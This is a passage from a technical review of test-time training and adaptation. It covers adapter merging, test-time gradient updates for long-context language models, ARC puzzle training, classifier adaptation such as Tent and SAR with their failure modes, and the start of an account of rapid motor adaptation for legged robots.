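4. The hypernetwork's frozen final stage decodes the corrected average into one adapter of the usual rank.

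Yang and colleagues trained the small transformer on groups of two to five SQuAD passages so that the merged adapter would give the same answers as each passage's own adapter. The table gives word-overlap scores on new SQuAD passages. With a separate adapter for each passage, the scores were 66.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 for SHINE.

| Merging method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
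|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join along the rank dimension | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average the weight changes, compress to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Average the latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generated adapters are easier to merge as latents than as weights. The most direct test is to compare the second and third rows, since neither method involves training. They differ by only about three points at most. Most of Latent Merger's lead comes from its trained correction, and the comparison includes no method trained to merge weights.

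Even the best method loses most of the content as the number of documents grows. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen scored 22.0 on SQuAD with no passage, so 30.2 with ten merged passages is a small gain. Doc-to-LoRA's 21.0 is close to Gemma's score without a passage in Charakorn and colleagues' tests. The merged adapter has the same rank however many documents it covers, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

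On 2WikiMultihopQA questions that combine facts from two documents, the merger trained on SQuAD got 36% right, no better than averaging the latents. Accuracy rose to 42% after Yang and colleagues trained the merger on a mixture that included two-document questions, using the base model with both documents in its prompt as the teacher.

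## Training a language model on the input it is reading

Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE turn a document into weight changes using a separate network that takes a lot of compute to train. Gradient descent can also do this, because a language model can train on any text by predicting each token from the ones before it. In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on its current input and then answers with the changed weights. The weights normally return to their starting values before the next input, so a bad update affects only one answer.

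### Dynamic evaluation and its mismatch

The idea began as dynamic evaluation. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, credit Mikolov and colleagues with pioneering it and Krause and colleagues with extending it. The model predicts token t with its current weights, then takes a gradient step on ℓₜ, the loss of that prediction:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α∇ℓₜ(θₜ₋₁)

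The model predicts each token before training on it, so its average loss is comparable with that of a model that never changes.

The weakness of dynamic evaluation is its starting weights, θ₀. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓₜ(θ₀), as though the weights would stay fixed, but dynamic evaluation changes them after every token. Tandon and colleagues instead choose θ₀ to minimise the average of ℓₜ(θₜ₋₁), the loss after the updates. This is MAML's outer loop with a text in place of a task. Unlike MAML, which needs a large collection of small datasets, this method can use any long text.

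The first test used a transformer with its attention removed, so it had access to only one previous token at a time. Over texts of 128 tokens, dynamic evaluation was only slightly better than making no updates. With meta-trained starting weights, the same kind of update made the model perform almost as well as one with full attention.

### End-to-End Test-Time Training

One update per token is slow and unstable, so the full method, TTT-E2E, works in batches:

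1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens. Its attention covers only the most recent 8,000.
2. It takes one gradient step on its average next-token loss over that batch. The step changes only feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers.
3. It reads the next batch with the changed weights, and so on to the end of the input.
4. While writing an answer, it takes another step each time it has produced a full batch of new tokens.

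Updating the attention weights as well made meta-training unstable. Each updated layer has a second feed-forward part that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a model with 760 million parameters and 24 layers, updating one or three layers stored too little of a long text. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained the largest on texts of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned versions of it on books at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E's prediction loss was lower than full attention's by about the same amount at every length. Without the updates, the short attention window had the worst loss of any method at 128,000 tokens. Two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, also fell behind full attention as texts grew longer.

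The advantage over full attention is small. In the 760-million-parameter model at 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.805, compared with 2.827 for full attention, or about 2% lower perplexity. Most of the advantage comes from early in the text, and some of it is present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the opening of a text because later updates will adapt them to the rest. Near the end of a long text, where memory matters most, the two methods were almost equal.

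The updates also don't preserve arbitrary details. In one test, the model had to find a passkey hidden in unrelated text. The second column below gives the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token attention window.

| Text length | Share inside the window | Window only, no updates | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
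| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's accuracy closely follows the second column, which suggests that it found the passkey only when the passkey was still inside the window. The updates keep information that helps predict the following text, and a random passkey doesn't help. Full attention is therefore better for finding a clause number or a dose in a long document.

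TTT-E2E's main practical advantage is speed. It uses the same amount of compute per token however long the input is, and at 128,000 tokens it processed the input 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Training requires differentiating through the updates, which made it 3.4 times slower than full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place. At 128,000 tokens, training was 1.2 times faster. Starting from an ordinary pretrained model might avoid most of the slowdown, but Tandon and colleagues left that for future work.

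The researchers didn't compare TTT-E2E with spending the same compute on longer reasoning. Their models had been trained only to continue text, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It's also uncertain how well the method would work in much larger models. Its advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters. Beyond that size it declined only slightly, and the researchers expect that decline to disappear.

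### A few updates on a long prompt

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, keep full attention and try to make it work better on one long prompt. Attention gives each earlier token a score and divides a fixed total among the tokens accordingly. If the relevant token leads m distracting tokens by a score of at most Δ, its share is at most

1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

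With a lead of 5, the share of attention can reach 60% when there are 100 distracting tokens, but can't exceed 1.5% when there are 10,000. Restoring it to 60% would take a lead of 9.6. Longer reasoning doesn't directly fix this, because each reasoning token reads the prompt through the same weak attention.

Their method changes only the query matrices:

1. The model reads the whole prompt once and stores the keys and values.
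2. It picks a random span of 128 tokens from the prompt and takes a gradient step on the next-token loss there. It does this 32 times.
3. It answers with the changed query matrices and the stored keys and values.

Changing any other weights would make the stored keys and values out of date. By the paper's estimate, one update of the whole model on a 100,000-token prompt would take as much compute as generating 120,000 tokens.

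Bansal and colleagues compared the method with longer reasoning. By their formula, the 32 updates use as much compute as 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 reasoning tokens, so they gave the reasoning baseline that many. The table gives average scores for Qwen3 models on two collections of long-document tasks.

| Test | Model size | Direct answer | 8,192 reasoning tokens | Query updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
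| LongBench-v2 | 1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| LongBench-v2 | 4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| LongBench-v2 | 8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 1.7B | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 4B | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| ZeroScrolls | 8B | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

Query updates improved the 4B model's results by 12.6 and 14.1 points over answering directly, the gains emphasised in the abstract, and by 6.1 and 8.6 points over reasoning. Reasoning was better on short inputs. When the 4B model had to find an error in a log of bank transactions, reasoning scored 36% and query updates 28% at 512 tokens. At 9,560 tokens, reasoning scored 1% and query updates 8.4%. On summaries, the updates helped less consistently.

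The two methods may not have used equal compute. According to the paper's timing tables, the same 32 updates are equivalent to only 77 to 1,434 reasoning tokens, depending on the model and the prompt length. If those tables are right, the reasoning baseline used more compute than the updates and still performed worse. However, Bansal and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each dataset using held-out examples, while the reasoning baseline used the model's recommended settings.

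The explanation is also less certain than the results. The paper proves that a gradient step raises the relevant token's share of attention when the loss measures that share directly. But the method uses next-token prediction loss on random spans, chosen without regard to the question. The 32 spans cover at most 4,096 tokens, about 4% of a 100,000-token prompt, so most of them will usually miss the relevant passage. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the share of attention on the relevant tokens rose in the paper's measurements, from 4% to 25% in the longest transaction logs.

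*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) retested query updates on RULER, a set of 13 mostly retrieval-based tasks, at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The average score changed by less than a point on three models and fell by 4.7 points on Mistral-7B. This isn't an exact replication, because the tests used one fixed learning rate and models without instruction training, but it suggests that the large gains depend on the model, the task or the tuning.

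### Computing the update in one step

Ouyang and colleagues' own method, TTT-NTP, needs no gradient steps when a user sends a prompt. It changes fast weights, meaning weights that a model rewrites for each input, and solves for the change directly. In selected layers, the fast weights are the last matrix of the feed-forward part, W:

1. The model reads the prompt once. At each position t, it records zₜ, the vector that W receives, and hₜ₊₁, the vector that enters the same feed-forward part at the next position.
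2. It computes the change ΔW that minimises

   Σₜ ‖P hₜ₊₁ − (W + ΔW) zₜ‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

   where P is a trained matrix and λ penalises large changes.
3. It adds a scaled version of ΔW to W, writes the answer, and restores W.

The update pushes each layer's output toward the internal signal that the next token produces. This takes much less compute than minimising the model's loss on the next token, which is what the name suggests the update does. For long prompts, the update uses only the last 8,192 tokens.

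A model has to learn to use such updates, so Ouyang and colleagues first trained each model on a further 0.1 to 2 billion tokens. The table gives average RULER scores. In-Place TTT, an earlier method, also rewrites feed-forward weights but derives its targets from several neighbouring positions.

| Model | Released model | Query updates | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
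| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 56.0 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 65.9 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

TTT-NTP was the only method that improved all four models. The further training alone made three of them worse, so the updates had to more than offset that loss to improve them.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute TTT-NTP's lead over In-Place TTT to the choice of target, but TTT-NTP also computes its update differently when answering. That difference has a large effect, since a simpler update toward the same target reduced Llama's average to 12.6. A separate experiment on Qwen3-4B is better evidence for their explanation because it kept the update rule fixed and varied only the target. Using the single next position as the target scored at least about five points higher than each of three averages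 over several positions, at every length.

The results on real documents are weaker. On 215 multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2, TTT-NTP raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 31.2%, or 12 more correct answers. Further training alone reached 29.3%, only four fewer correct answers than TTT-NTP. The comparison also has no baseline with longer reasoning, so it's unclear whether that would be a better use of the extra training and computation.

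### Puzzles with a few examples

A prompt sometimes contains worked examples as well as text. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues used such examples to train a temporary LoRA adapter for each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

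A handful of pairs is very little training data, so the method makes more:

1. It removes one pair from the puzzle and treats it as the test, with the remaining pairs as examples. Each pair takes a turn.
2. It flips, rotates and recolours the resulting practice puzzles and reorders their examples, up to 250 practice puzzles in total.
3. It trains a new LoRA adapter on them.
4. The adapted model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The method reverses the transformations and takes a vote, keeping the two most common answers.

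Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on other, artificial puzzles. In tests on 80 puzzles with a 1-billion-parameter model, test-time training then raised the number solved about sixfold. The paper reports this as a rise from 5% to 29%, but its other percentages are consistent with this result only if 29 is the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36% of the 80.

Without the flips, rotations and recolourings, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles. It solved 11 fewer when trained on each pair separately, without the others as examples, and seven fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. So the gain depended on turning the examples into many practice puzzles of the same form as the real one. However, sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. There, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% with ten examples per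 task.

On ARC's full public validation set, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0%, or 61.9% when combined with a method that writes programs to solve the puzzles. The paper describes the second figure as matching average human performance. The best verified scores on the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, have since passed 97%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), but those scores aren't evidence for test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues' models produced each grid directly, with no written reasoning, so their main results don't show how test-time training compares with reasoning for longer.

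### Training on several attempts at a problem

Most hard problems come without worked examples, but models can produce attempts at them. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the text of eight attempts at a problem, written by several models. The adapted model then solves the problem without the attempts in its prompt. The adapter's starting weights come from meta-training on mathematics problems, with solutions by stronger models as the target.

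The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. In the third column, the model reads the attempts in its prompt and reasons about them. In the last column, it reasons for up to 16,000 tokens with no attempts in its prompt.

| Model | Attempts supplied | Attempts in the prompt | Attempts in the adapter | Long reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | All eight wrong | 13.0% | 23.6% | 28.5% |
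| Qwen3-1.7B | At most three right | 25.8% | 35.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | All eight wrong | 19.6% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | At most three right | 34.9% | 57.6% | 46.7% |

Training an adapter on the attempts worked better than reasoning over them in the prompt, even when every attempt was wrong. It was also faster, though it needed about 6 GB more memory. Training took 1.9 seconds, and the whole process took 25 seconds for the smaller model, compared with 55 seconds for reasoning in the prompt.

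Further tests suggest that the adapter learns something from the attempts themselves. In one set of tests with only wrong attempts, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.0% after the update. Training on attempts at other problems lowered accuracy to 4.0%. Taking a vote among eight adapters, each trained on one attempt, gave 11.7%.

Wu and colleagues compared the adapter with several other ways of combining attempts, using matched compute. When at most three attempts were right, the smaller model's adapter scored 35.4%, while using a separate scoring model to choose among ten attempts scored 29.1%. More votes didn't help, as voting over 18 attempts took 1.5 times the compute and scored 22.6%.

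The paper didn't compare the adapter method with longer reasoning at equal compute. At about two operations per parameter per token, the 1.7B model needs roughly 56 trillion operations to write 16,000 tokens, plus those for attention. The paper reports 1,050 trillion for the adapter method, including the eight attempts. Long reasoning therefore used much less compute and was still more accurate when all eight attempts were wrong.

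The other two rows, where the adapter leads, aren't a fair comparison either, because the adapter could learn from corrected attempts that the model reasoning alone never received. When all 40 original attempts at a question failed, Wu and colleagues gave stronger models the right answer and had them correct some of those attempts. Nobody could supply such corrections for a new problem that every available model gets wrong.

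## Adapting a classifier on unlabelled deployment data

In deployment, images reach a classifier without labels, and it can't train on them by predicting the next token, as a language model does with text. Test-time adaptation therefore relies on other signals that need no labels. Some methods use the averages of the network's internal activations, which shift when the camera or the weather changes. Others use the model's confidence in its own predictions.

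### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

For each feature map, batch normalisation computes

h ← γ(h − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map's activations, normally recorded during training, and γ and β are trained numbers.

Suppose a feature map had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. An activation of 1.5 is now one standard deviation above average. But normalizing it with the recorded training statistics gives (1.5 − 4)/2 = −1.25, which many networks then set to zero. Normalizing it with the new statistics gives (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same value that an activation one standard deviation above average had in training.

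Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, corrected the statistics as follows:

1. The network processes a batch of n unlabelled images.
2. At each normalisation layer, it computes the mean and variance of every feature map over the batch.
3. It mixes these with the training statistics, so that μ = (N·μ_train + n·μ_new)/(N + n), and does the same for the variance.
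4. It normalises with the mixture and passes the result to the next layer.

N is the weight given to the training statistics, measured in images. With N = 0 the network ignores the training statistics, and with a very large N it does not adapt. Schneider and colleagues recommend a value between 8 and 128 when batches contain fewer than 32 images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) tested the same basic idea under the name AdaBN and also found large gains.

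The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity to 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. A 50-layer network scored 39.2% unadapted, 48.6% with batches of eight images, and 50.7% with statistics from all the images that shared a corruption. With N = 0, adaptation needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model and improved little beyond 32.

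Recomputing the averages only works if the images in a batch share the same disturbance. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, recomputing raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%, because one set of averages can't suit fog and noise at once. It also did not improve results on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs, or on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that such networks misclassify. For the largest network they tested, pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it made results on ImageNet-C slightly worse.

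Many newer networks, including most transformers, use group or layer normalisation instead. These compute their averages within each image, so they have no recorded statistics to replace.

### Tent: lowering the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added gradient steps to the recomputed statistics. Tent changes the same kind of scales and shifts as FiLM, but it sets them by gradient descent on the model's own predictions:

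1. The network processes a batch using that batch's normalisation statistics, discarding the ones from training.
2. It outputs its predictions and computes their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
3. It takes a gradient step that lowers this entropy. The step changes only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.
4. It processes the next batch with the new γ and β, and continues for as long as images arrive.

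The entropy of a prediction that gives class c the probability p_c is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

With two classes and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.056. Moving from the first prediction to the second therefore counts as a large improvement, whether or not the favoured class is right. If it is wrong, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.01.

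The gradient shows the same thing. Let z be the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", so that the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then

∂H/∂z = −z·p(1 − p)

A gradient step raises z when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative, so it always strengthens the model's current prediction. This can still improve accuracy, because confident predictions are more often right and all the images share γ and β. A change that increases the model's confidence on clear images may also move an ambiguous image to the correct side of the decision boundary.

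The table gives accuracies from Wang and colleagues' tests. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small, corrupted photographs from 10 and 100 classes respectively. In these tests, the model adapted to all the test images before making its final predictions.

| Test | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
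| Trained on house numbers, tested on handwritten digits | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Trained on handwritten digits, tested on house numbers | 28.7% | – | 20.2% |

On the corrupted photographs, the new statistics account for more than four fifths of Tent's gain. The gradient steps matter more when a classifier trained on house numbers is adapted to handwritten digits, where they supply 5.7 of the 8.2 points gained. When the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and adapted to house numbers, Tent did worse than the unadapted model. Tent also gave no improvement on ImageNet-V2, and when Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of only γ and β, it never did better than no adaptation.

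When a model that is right only 28.7% of the time becomes more confident, it mostly reinforces its mistakes. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how far the features of misclassified images lie from the final-layer weights of each class. ("Neural collapse" is a regularity in well-trained networks, unrelated to the failure described below.) The features lay closer to the wrong class than to the right one. That is almost true by definition, but the gap also widened as corruption became more severe, so the model's own predictions make worse training targets just when adaptation is most needed.

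### How a model collapses to one class

Entropy reaches its minimum of zero whenever the model assigns probability 1 to a single class for every image. A model that does this might separate cats from dogs correctly, or it might label every image a cat.

Minimising entropy by gradient descent can lead a classifier to assign every input to the same class. Suppose a batch contains three cats and one dog, and the model classifies all four correctly with 88% confidence, so z, the log-odds of "cat", is 2 for the cats and −2 for the dog. Suppose adaptation can only add the same number b to every z. At first, each cat's gradient raises b and the dog's lowers it by the same amount, so b rises overall. Once b passes 2, the model classifies the dog as a cat, and the dog's gradient raises b too. At b = 4, average entropy has fallen from 0.365 to 0.104, but accuracy has fallen from 100% to 75%. With two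 cats and two dogs, the gradients would have cancelled and b would have stayed at zero.

Wang and colleagues knew that a single prediction can reach zero entropy trivially, and relied on batches with shared parameters to prevent it. The example suggests that this protection depends on what the batch contains. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identified three common situations in which it fails:

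- **Small batches.** One image gives a poor estimate of the normalisation statistics, and its gradient has no others to balance it.
- **Mixed shifts.** One set of statistics and one set of updates have to serve several corruptions.
- **Classes that arrive in blocks.** In a batch of nothing but cats, subtracting the batch average removes much of what the cats have in common, which the classifier needs. The entropy gradients also all favour the same few classes.

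Batch normalisation makes all three worse. Without adaptation, a network that uses it classified 18.0% of images correctly at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. Adapting the network with Tent lowered its accuracy to 2.1% when the images arrived in class order, and to 0.1%, the same as guessing, when they arrived one at a time.

Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable but could still collapse. With group normalisation, Tent lowered average accuracy from 30.6% to 25.1% even under mild conditions, with shuffled images and one corruption at a time. In the collapses that Niu and colleagues examined, the gradients first became very large and then shrank almost to zero. By then the model classified every image with near-total confidence, so further entropy minimisation produced gradients too small to undo the damage.

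### Filtering, flat minima and resets

Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, combines three remedies. The first is a filter that skips the update for any image whose prediction has an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1,000, or 2.76 nats, which is about the entropy of a prediction split evenly across 16 classes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) credits an earlier method, EATA, with introducing this kind of filter, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes the EATA paper's finding that updates on high-entropy images can lower accuracy. The filter can't catch confident mistakes, and it lets every image through once a model has collapsed.

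SAR also looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters barely change the entropy, so that one bad update does little damage. It minimises

max E(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where E is the entropy and ρ is a small radius, 0.05 in the experiments. In practice, the method computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient again there, and applies that second gradient to the original parameters.

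Finally, SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original γ and β if that average falls very low, because extreme confidence can be a sign of collapse. A later section covers other ways to monitor a deployed model.

Tent scored an average of 37.2% across the three difficult situations on a vision transformer. Adding the filter raised this to 52.9%, then adding the search for flat minima raised it to 55.8%, and adding the reset raised it to 57.1%. The filter also saves time, because the gradient steps use only the images that pass it. In a timing test on 50,000 images, SAR took 115 seconds and Tent took 110, although SAR computes two gradients for each image it uses.

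A newer version, SAR², keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and adds two penalties. One discourages different features from carrying the same information. The other penalises the model for favouring any class at the midpoint of all the class averages. Each class counts equally in the midpoint, however often it appears in the stream, so a long run of cats has less influence.

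The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. In the "corruptions in sequence" rows, classes arrive in order and the model adapts to one corruption after another without being reset.

| Network and data | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation, one image at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| Group normalisation, classes in order | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
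| Group normalisation, mixed corruptions | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Group normalisation, corruptions in sequence | 30.6% | 0.4% | 27.4% | 49.3% |
| Transformer, one image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Transformer, classes in order | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| Transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |
| Transformer, corruptions in sequence | 29.9% | 2.3% | 60.9% | 63.4% |

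Tent's average accuracy was below the unadapted model's in six of the eight rows, and the other two averages mask collapses in individual results. When adapting to one image at a time, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on out-of-focus images from 29.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on one kind of noise from 6.7% to 1.0%.

SAR's remedies reduce the risk but do not remove it. With group normalisation and corruptions in sequence, SAR did worse than no adaptation. With classes in order, it scored 7.1% on images with elastic distortion, compared with 18.7% for the unadapted network. SAR² had a higher average score than the unadapted network in every test. In the hardest group-normalisation test, it did worse than the unadapted network on only one corruption, by 0.1 points. However, SAR² used learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's, so the penalties may not explain all of the difference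 between the two methods. All of these tests used artificial corruptions.

The most cautious remedy is to reset the model after every image. MEMO, an earlier method, makes many altered copies of one image, adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of the average prediction across them, and then restores the original weights. This stops errors from accumulating, but it also discards anything useful learned from earlier images. On mixed corruptions, MEMO scored 31.2% with group normalisation and 39.1% with the transformer. It took about 500 times as long as Tent in Niu and colleagues' timing test.

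### The best method depends on the shift

Huang and colleagues' comparison of methods for CLIP covers corruptions, natural shifts and specialised subjects. Because CLIP compares an image with a written label for each class, a method can adapt more than the normalisation layers. TPS uses altered copies of the current image to shift the features of each label. OnZeta changes no weights and uses the predictions so far to estimate how common each class is. DeYO works like Tent but chooses images for its updates by both entropy and how much the prediction relies on shape.

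The natural shifts in the table are sketches, artistic renderings, newly collected photographs and difficult photographs. Ten datasets cover the specialised subjects, which include pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

| Method | What it adapts | Natural shifts | Specialised subjects | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
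| SAR | Normalisation layers | 57.5% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| TPS | Label features | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | Class frequencies | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |

Updating the normalisation layers gained up to 9.5 points on corrupted images but less than one point elsewhere. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that these layers control, whereas a sketch differs from a photograph in more abstract ways. They argue that evidence from many images helps with specialised subjects because one image gives little information about how unfamiliar classes differ.

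Even the best method for a type of shift can lower accuracy on a particular dataset. TPS reduced accuracy on pet images from 88.2% to 80.7%, and OnZeta reduced it from 93.3% to 91.1% on images of everyday objects. OnZeta's largest gain, from 42.0% to 58.0%, was on satellite images.

The learning rate is also a problem, because choosing it well requires labelled data from the new setting. Across the rates that Huang and colleagues tried, the best and worst results differed by 7.1 points for TPS and 5.3 points for TPT, which represents the wording of the labels as vectors and tunes them.

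TPT normally resets after every image. Without the resets, its accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at around 3%. Accumulated errors can therefore ruin a model even when its normalisation layers stay fixed.

When classes arrived in blocks, most of the CLIP methods did little better than the unadapted model, though they did not collapse. Two others, StatA and MOON, use the order of the images. For example, if the last fifty images were all cats, the next one is probably a cat too. When each class arrived separately, StatA scored 53.5% and MOON 71.0%. MOON's advantage depends on this ordering, so a developer shouldn't expect it on shuffled images.

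### Counting the time that adaptation takes

Most of these comparisons let each method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured what happens when time is limited. They used a 50-layer network with batch normalisation, batches of 64 images and the highest severity of ImageNet-C, and scored each method in three ways:

- **Deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and any batch the model misses scores zero. The score is the share of batches processed times the accuracy on them.
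- **Delay penalty.** A correct answer is worth 1/(1 + d/(T − λ)), where d is the extra delay, λ is the normal processing time of 39.9 milliseconds, and T is the total waiting time at which the answer loses half its value.
- **Time budget.** The model may spend a fixed total time on adaptation, after which its weights and statistics stay frozen.

The table gives the strictest version of each. Batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, T is 50 milliseconds, and the budget is one second for about 50,000 images.

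| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | Deadlines | Delay penalty | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only (AdaBN) | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Without a time limit, Tent and SAR were far more accurate than the unadapted model, but they scored lower than it under all three strict limits. With deadlines, Tent processed 41.2% of the batches at 40.3% accuracy, for an overall accuracy of 16.6%. SAR processed only 20.6% of the batches, so it couldn't have matched AdaBN's overall accuracy even if it had classified every image in them correctly.

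Averaged over 15 corruptions, AdaBN beat the unadapted model in every column. It scored lower on out-of-focus images, with 15.1% without a time limit against 17.9% for the unadapted model.

Tent and SAR scored near zero under the time budget because they froze with normalisation statistics from too few images. They used up their one second of adaptation time within about the first 20 batches, and accuracy on the remaining batches fell to 0.1%. SHOT-IM, another gradient-based method, kept the training statistics and scored 32.2%. A developer could probably avoid this failure by handling the statistics differently when adaptation stops.

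The other results depend heavily on how strict the limit is. If T is one second instead of 50 milliseconds, Tent keeps about 94% of its accuracy under the formula, enough to beat AdaBN. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the ranking of methods was almost the same as with no time limit. CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a limit, but over all 240 combinations of time limit and corruption, it came first in only 29 and did worse than the unadapted model in 79. ETA, a version of Tent that filters out unreliable images, came first most often.

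Sreeram and colleagues used one graphics card, one random seed and each method's default settings. In their set-up, a single copy of the model alternates between predicting and updating. Tent delivers its predictions after 41.1 milliseconds, only slightly later than the unadapted model, and the update then takes another 56 milliseconds. If there are pauses between requests, the update can run then, and users would hardly notice it.

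## Adapting robots, drones and vehicles while they operate

Unlike a classifier on a server, which can be updated between requests, a walking robot or flying drone has to adapt without pausing. Its controller issues new commands 50 to 100 times a second, and each command affects what the sensors measure next. The controller adapts using the recent history of commands and their effects. If a leg moves less than commanded, for example, the robot may be carrying a load. This feedback needs no labels and arrives almost immediately, but a bad command during data collection can make the robot fall or crash.

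These conditions rule out several methods from earlier sections. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient steps on a whole network are too slow to run on board at the speed of the control loop and can produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the machine. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier walking method that needed four to eight minutes of data in each new setting, during which a robot without a suitable gait could fall and break. Both groups therefore did nearly all the training in advance, leaving only a small calculation to run while the machine operates.

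### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues' method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), controls a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg. Training takes place entirely in simulation, where the computer has access to conditions that the real robot can't measure directly:

1. An encoder compresses 17 hidden conditions (the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and ground height) into a summary z of eight numbers.
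2. A walking policy receives z, the robot's current state and its previous command, and outputs target angles for the joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
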